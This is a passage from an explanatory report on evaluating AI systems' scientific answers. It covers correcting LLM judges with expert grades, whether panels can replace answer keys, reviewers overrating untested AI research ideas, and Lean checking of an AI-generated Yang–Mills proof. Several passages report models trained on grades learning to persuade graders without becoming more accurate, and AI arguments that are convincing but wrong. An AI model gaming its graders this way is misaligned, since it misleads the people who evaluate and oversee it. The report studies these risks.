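If the experts' grades have a standard deviation of 0.7, their 100 grades alone would give a standard error of 0.7/√100 = 0.070. Matching 0.044 without the judge would take 250 expert grades. Most of the remaining error comes from the 100 differences, so having the judge grade another 10,000 answers would reduce it very little.

The example's standard deviations imply an unusually high correlation of 0.82 between the judge's grades and the experts'. Bao's untrained judges reached 0.35 at best. With a correlation of 0.35, the differences would have a standard deviation of about 0.75 and the standard error would be 0.077, which is larger than it would be without the judge.

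Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes a version that avoids this problem by first using the judge's grades to predict the experts'. A poor judge then gets little weight. Kim's formulas show how many expert grades a project needs to match the precision of 100 expert grades without a judge:

| Correlation between judge and experts | Expert grades needed with 200 answers judged | With 400 answers judged |
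|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 95 | 92 |
| 0.89 | 33 | 25 |

Kim also recommends collecting more expert grades where the judge is less reliable. In one example, the judge predicts experts' grades well on half of 1,000 items and poorly on the other half. The best plan has experts grade 33 items from the first half and 61 from the second. That total of 94 is only slightly below the roughly 101 needed if the work were spread evenly.

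The correction is valid only if experts grade a random sample of the same kind of answers that the judge grades alone. Each system also needs its own sample, because a judge may overrate one system and not another, as happened with Elicit. With the figures above, the gap between two systems' corrected averages would have to be about 0.12 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.19 using expert grades alone. Small samples can leave rankings uncertain. When *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) ranked models on GPQA this way with 5% of the items labelled, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.77, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.89.

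The method corrects the judge's average grade but can't identify which individual grades are wrong. Because it uses the experts' grades as the standard, any bias the experts share remains in the estimate. When experts split into camps on a contested question, researchers can calculate a separate correction for each camp. If the judge's average is 1.50, and one camp's grades average 0.20 lower and the other's 0.50 lower, the corrected averages are 1.30 and 1.00, and the researchers should report both.

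## Deciding whether expert grades can replace an answer key

Correcting an automated grader with experts' grades makes those grades the standard, in place of the usual answer key. An answer key stays fixed once grading starts, gives a response the same score every time, whoever applies it, and allows comparisons between years. Expert grades have these properties only partly, and how much that matters depends on what the grades are for.

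### What an answer key provides

A rubric can stay fixed too, but graders may read it differently, as the UK AI Security Institute's experts and its LLM judge did. Saving the rubric's wording with a few example answers at each grade helps later graders apply the same standard. A fixed standard can still be wrong, as the errors in published answer keys show. Anyone who finds a faulty entry in a key can correct every score that relied on it, but scores can't be corrected this way when a panel of graders shares a mistaken habit.

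A program with an answer key also gives the same score on every run. To measure how repeatable a panel's grades are, researchers would need a second panel of similar experts to grade the same answers. The NeurIPS organisers had two committees review the same papers, and each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An average over several hundred answers should be much more repeatable than a decision about one, so researchers should test the repeatability of whichever figure they plan to publish.

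Comparisons between years are harder. Suppose a panel graded 40 answers in 2025 and grades them again in 2026, mixed in with answers from a new system. The old answers averaged 1.20 the first time and 1.05 the second, so the panel seems to have become 0.15 points stricter. If the new system averages 1.30, its score by the 2025 standard would be 1.45. But if the changes in individual grades have a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin of error on the 0.15-point shift is about as large as the shift itself, and the panel may not have changed. Regrading 160 answers would halve the margin.

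The old answers may also deserve lower grades now. For example, a 2025 answer that said nobody had seen a diverging length scale in LSCO is now out of date. Graders would be right to mark it down, and researchers would be wrong to add the drop in its grade back to the new system's score. Researchers could ask graders to judge each answer by the literature of its date, but this would reveal which answers are old. A simpler method is to measure strictness only on answers about points that haven't changed.

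A panel's score on a contested question depends on who is on the panel. Publishing each camp's average score partly solves this, because readers can then calculate the score for any mix of views they think is fair.

### Ranking systems, certifying an answer and training a model

Using expert grades to rank AI systems requires the least from the graders. Suppose one expert grades each answer from 0 to 2, the grades have a standard deviation of 0.7, and 40% of their variance reflects the quality of the answers. With 200 questions, the difference between two systems' averages has a standard error of about 0.07, so a gap of 0.14 points would be statistically significant. This assumes that the grades are independent and that the graders are not biased towards either system.

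Certifying a single answer, perhaps before a laboratory acts on it, is much harder. In the same example, the error in one expert's grade has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √0.6, or 0.54, so the true grade could be about a point higher or lower on a scale only two points long. Averaging the grades of six independent experts would reduce that margin to about 0.4 points. Having experts check the claims that the conclusion depends on is often more useful. If one of them finds that a cited paper reports the opposite result, five high grades from the others don't make the answer safe to use.

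Training a model on expert grades is even riskier, because it rewards the answers with the highest grades, including those that experts overrated. The highest-graded of 100 answers will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the grades have a reliability of 0.4, only about 40% of that lead reflects better quality, and the rest is grading error. Training repeats this selection many times, so the model can learn whatever leads graders to overrate an answer. The models in Wen and colleagues' experiment became more convincing in this way, without becoming much more accurate. Grades that are good enough to rank finished systems may therefore be unsuitable for training, and a developer who trains on them needs new grades from other experts to test the result.

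With an answer key, a model can still learn to reach the listed answer by bad reasoning, but it can't earn marks for a wrong answer by being persuasive.

### Do experts' grades of ideas predict results?

Researchers can check whether expert grades were a good guide by later running the proposed experiments. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this for ideas from their earlier study, in which reviewers had rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones. They recruited researchers to carry out the ideas, and 43 finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. Each researcher chose some preferred topics and received a random idea from them, without learning whether it came from a human or an AI. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method.

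Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code, again without knowing who or what had produced the ideas. These are the average scores out of 10:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
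| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by one to two points on every measure, while the human ideas' scores fell noticeably only on the overall measure. The AI ideas' drop was larger by a statistically significant margin on all four measures. Human ideas finished slightly ahead, but that lead was not significant when each idea counted once. It was significant on some measures when the team treated all 181 reviews as independent, but the reviews were not independent because each project received four or five.

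The reviewers' comments help to explain the drop. Reviewers of the untested ideas often assumed that the method would work, and one admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of the finished projects could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI ideas were also too ambitious for a three-month project. Six of them proposed studies with human evaluators, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. In one case, a reviewer of the idea had praised the planned study with native speakers, and a reviewer of the finished project criticised its absence. But the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further when the researchers excluded those six.

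This result casts doubt on expert grades even for ranking, their least demanding use. Before the experiments, experts scored the AI ideas significantly higher on all four measures, but that advantage disappeared once there were results. More reviewers would not have helped if they had all made the same optimistic assumption.

Individual ideas' scores before and after the experiments were also only weakly correlated, and the correlation was moderately negative for the AI ideas' excitement scores. Noise in the reviews explains some of this weakness. Scores from two halves of the original reviewers correlated only 0.26 on novelty, which implies a reliability of about 0.41 for their combined average. If a single review of a finished project has a reliability of 0.34, the average for journal reviews, the average of about four reviews would have a reliability of 0.68. The highest correlation we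 could then expect, even if an idea's quality never changed, is √(0.41 × 0.68), or about 0.53.

The study has several other limits. Its outcome measure is another set of expert grades, although the later reviewers could see experimental results. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons according to the team. Researchers spent less time on AI ideas than on human ones (94 hours against 113), though reviewers rated the quality of the code equally. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems' ideas, but better evidence about reviewers, who still have the same difficulty judging untested work.

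### When experts know that they can't predict

Experts may be better at recognising which results they can predict. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, in *SciPredict*, built 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology experiments that first appeared after March 2025. One question describes an attempt to freeze the larvae of a marine worm and asks which of several protective chemicals would leave the most larvae alive. (The answer was that all the chemicals tested individually did equally well.)

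Specialists in the relevant subfields answered about 20% of the questions correctly, and 15 language models from 2025 or earlier scored between 14% and 26%. The specialists also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5% on questions they judged infeasible and about 80% on those they judged feasible. The models' own feasibility ratings did not predict their accuracy, which stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. But the models did better on questions the specialists had rated as feasible, so the specialists' ratings reflect something about the questions and not just what each specialist knew.

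At most a fifth of the questions can have received the top rating, where accuracy was 80%, because overall accuracy was 20% and accuracy was at least 5% at every level. Question format may also explain some of the difference in accuracy between levels. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so 5% accuracy suggests that the questions rated infeasible were mostly numerical or free-text ones, which are harder to guess.

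The specialists in this study predicted the results of experiments, which may differ from grading an AI's answer. They saw a neutral description of an experiment, whereas a grader reads an argument that may be persuasive but wrong, like those that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators. Researchers could easily measure how much this affects scientific graders by asking them to rate how feasible it is to predict the result, before and after reading the AI's answer, and comparing both ratings with the eventual result. Until then, a panel should at least be able to say that a claim needs an experiment, instead of having to grade it as right or wrong.

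### Using the literature instead of a panel

Replacing the panel with a count of what specialists have published would be much cheaper. Cheng and colleagues started with about 180,000 papers on superconductivity, kept the most-cited tenth from each year, and had GPT-5 mini score them for support of the nine mechanisms. The prompt included about 25 examples that specialists had labelled. Of the papers, 5,446 scored above zero for at least one mechanism.

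Cheng and colleagues tested the method on 50 randomly chosen papers. They reworded the prompt and the papers' abstracts, varied the temperature and tried five OpenAI models. The mechanisms' relative order and the spread of scores changed little, and the largest differences were between models. They conclude that the method extracts "reliable scientific knowledge".

Stable scores can still be wrong, like those of the invented graders X and Y. Suppose an abstract reports magnetic fluctuations in a cuprate but doesn't claim that they cause pairing. A model that has learned to associate the two might give the paper 4 out of 5 for the magnetic mechanism every time, even when researchers reword the prompt. Other models from the same company may have learned the same association. The overall spread of scores could also stay stable while the scores of individual papers change.

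Specialists could test for such errors by scoring a few hundred new abstracts themselves and comparing their scores with the model's, paper by paper. The study's main text doesn't report such a comparison. It instead cites patterns that specialists would expect, such as a link between magnetic fluctuations and neutron scattering. These patterns are somewhat reassuring, but a model could reproduce a well-known link from its training even if it misread many of the papers.

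Even a perfect count of published opinion would not show which mechanism is right. Overturned papers, such as those on s-wave pairing in electron-doped cuprates, remain in the literature, and one productive group can publish ten papers on the same idea. To account for influence and evidence, Cheng and colleagues multiplied each score by the paper's citations and by a factor that favours newer techniques. With their settings, a technique introduced in 1950 counts for about a twelfth as much as one introduced in 2000, regardless of the results. These weights raised the support for charge-density waves (regular ripples in the density of electrons) in cuprates without any new measurement. The method also doesn't distinguish approving citations from critical ones, so a mistaken paper could gain weight each time someone cites it to refute it.

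Cheng and colleagues agree that citations don't necessarily reflect the truth and that their method can't replace expert judgement. The method could still help a panel grade an answer's account of the debate by listing the mechanisms and papers that a fair account might need to mention.

### What software and experts each checked in the Yang–Mills proof

In mathematics, software can take over more of the experts' work. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, has a consistent mathematical definition in four dimensions. The proof came with a version in Lean, a computer language that lets a program check every logical step. Five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, then examined the proof.

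Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they think it does. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that helps mathematicians learn Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

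Lean would reject any proof of that statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because its proof will pass and may seem to show more than it does. According to Xena, OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that the code passed might assume it did.

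The Yang–Mills committee therefore concentrated on the theorem's statement. In an update on 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing its definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version with the informal proof. On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the hard question had been "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

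The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. Lean can't detect this, because a proof is valid with or without citations. Someone has to know the earlier work, recognise its ideas in a new form and judge how much the proof relies on them. The people best able to do this may have written some of that work, so members of a panel that judges credit should declare their connections to the earlier work.

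The committee gave a joint verdict, which doesn't show how far its members agreed. This matters little for the theorem, since other mathematicians can read the definitions and repeat the tests. It matters more for credit, which another five experts might judge differently. The committee at first withheld material while checking it, which caused considerable controversy. On 25 November it released everything it still held and marked each item as unassessed, so other experts no longer have to wait for its verdict.

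### Conditions for using expert grades

Whether expert grades can replace an answer key depends on five conditions: qualified and independent graders, measured agreement, stable criteria, a retained set of graded answers, and later outcomes where they exist. The table shows how they apply to a settled question, one that was open but testable before the larvae experiment, and a contested one.

| Condition | Settled: at what doping does the Lifshitz transition occur in LSCO? | Testable: which chemical will keep the most frozen larvae alive? | Contested: does the specific-heat peak point to a quantum critical point? |
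|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, independent graders | Photoemission specialists write the key | Specialists in freezing living tissue, with no stake in any of the chemicals | Physicists from each camp, who declare their views first |
| Measured agreement | Two specialists check the entry separately | At least two experts grade each answer and rate how predictable the result is | Researchers report agreement within and between camps |
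| Stable criteria | The key states the method and accepted range | Researchers fix the exposure time and the measure of survival in advance | The rubric covers the argument and the account of the debate, with no points for the conclusion |
| Retained graded answers | Useful for testing the grading program | Needed if grading continues before the result arrives | Needed for every new round, with the date of each answer |
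| Later outcomes | Already measured | The experiment supplies the answer | New measurements may narrow the dispute without ending it |
| Can expert grades replace the key? | They don't need to | Provisionally, until the result arrives | For ranking arguments, but not for certifying the conclusion |

Once the result of a testable question is known, it serves as the answer key for the conclusion, and researchers can check the experts' grades against it. Suppose experts graded 100 answers to such questions, of which 30 turned out to be right. If they passed 24 of the right answers and 35 of the wrong ones, an answer that passed would have a 41% chance of being right (24 out of 59). That is only a little better than the 30% for all the answers, so the grades would be a poor substitute for the next set of experiments. Experts would still need to grade the explanations.

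If the camps prefer different systems on the contested question, the panel should publish two rankings. Training a model on the panel's grades on that question is also risky, because the model would probably learn to argue for whichever camp supplied more of them.
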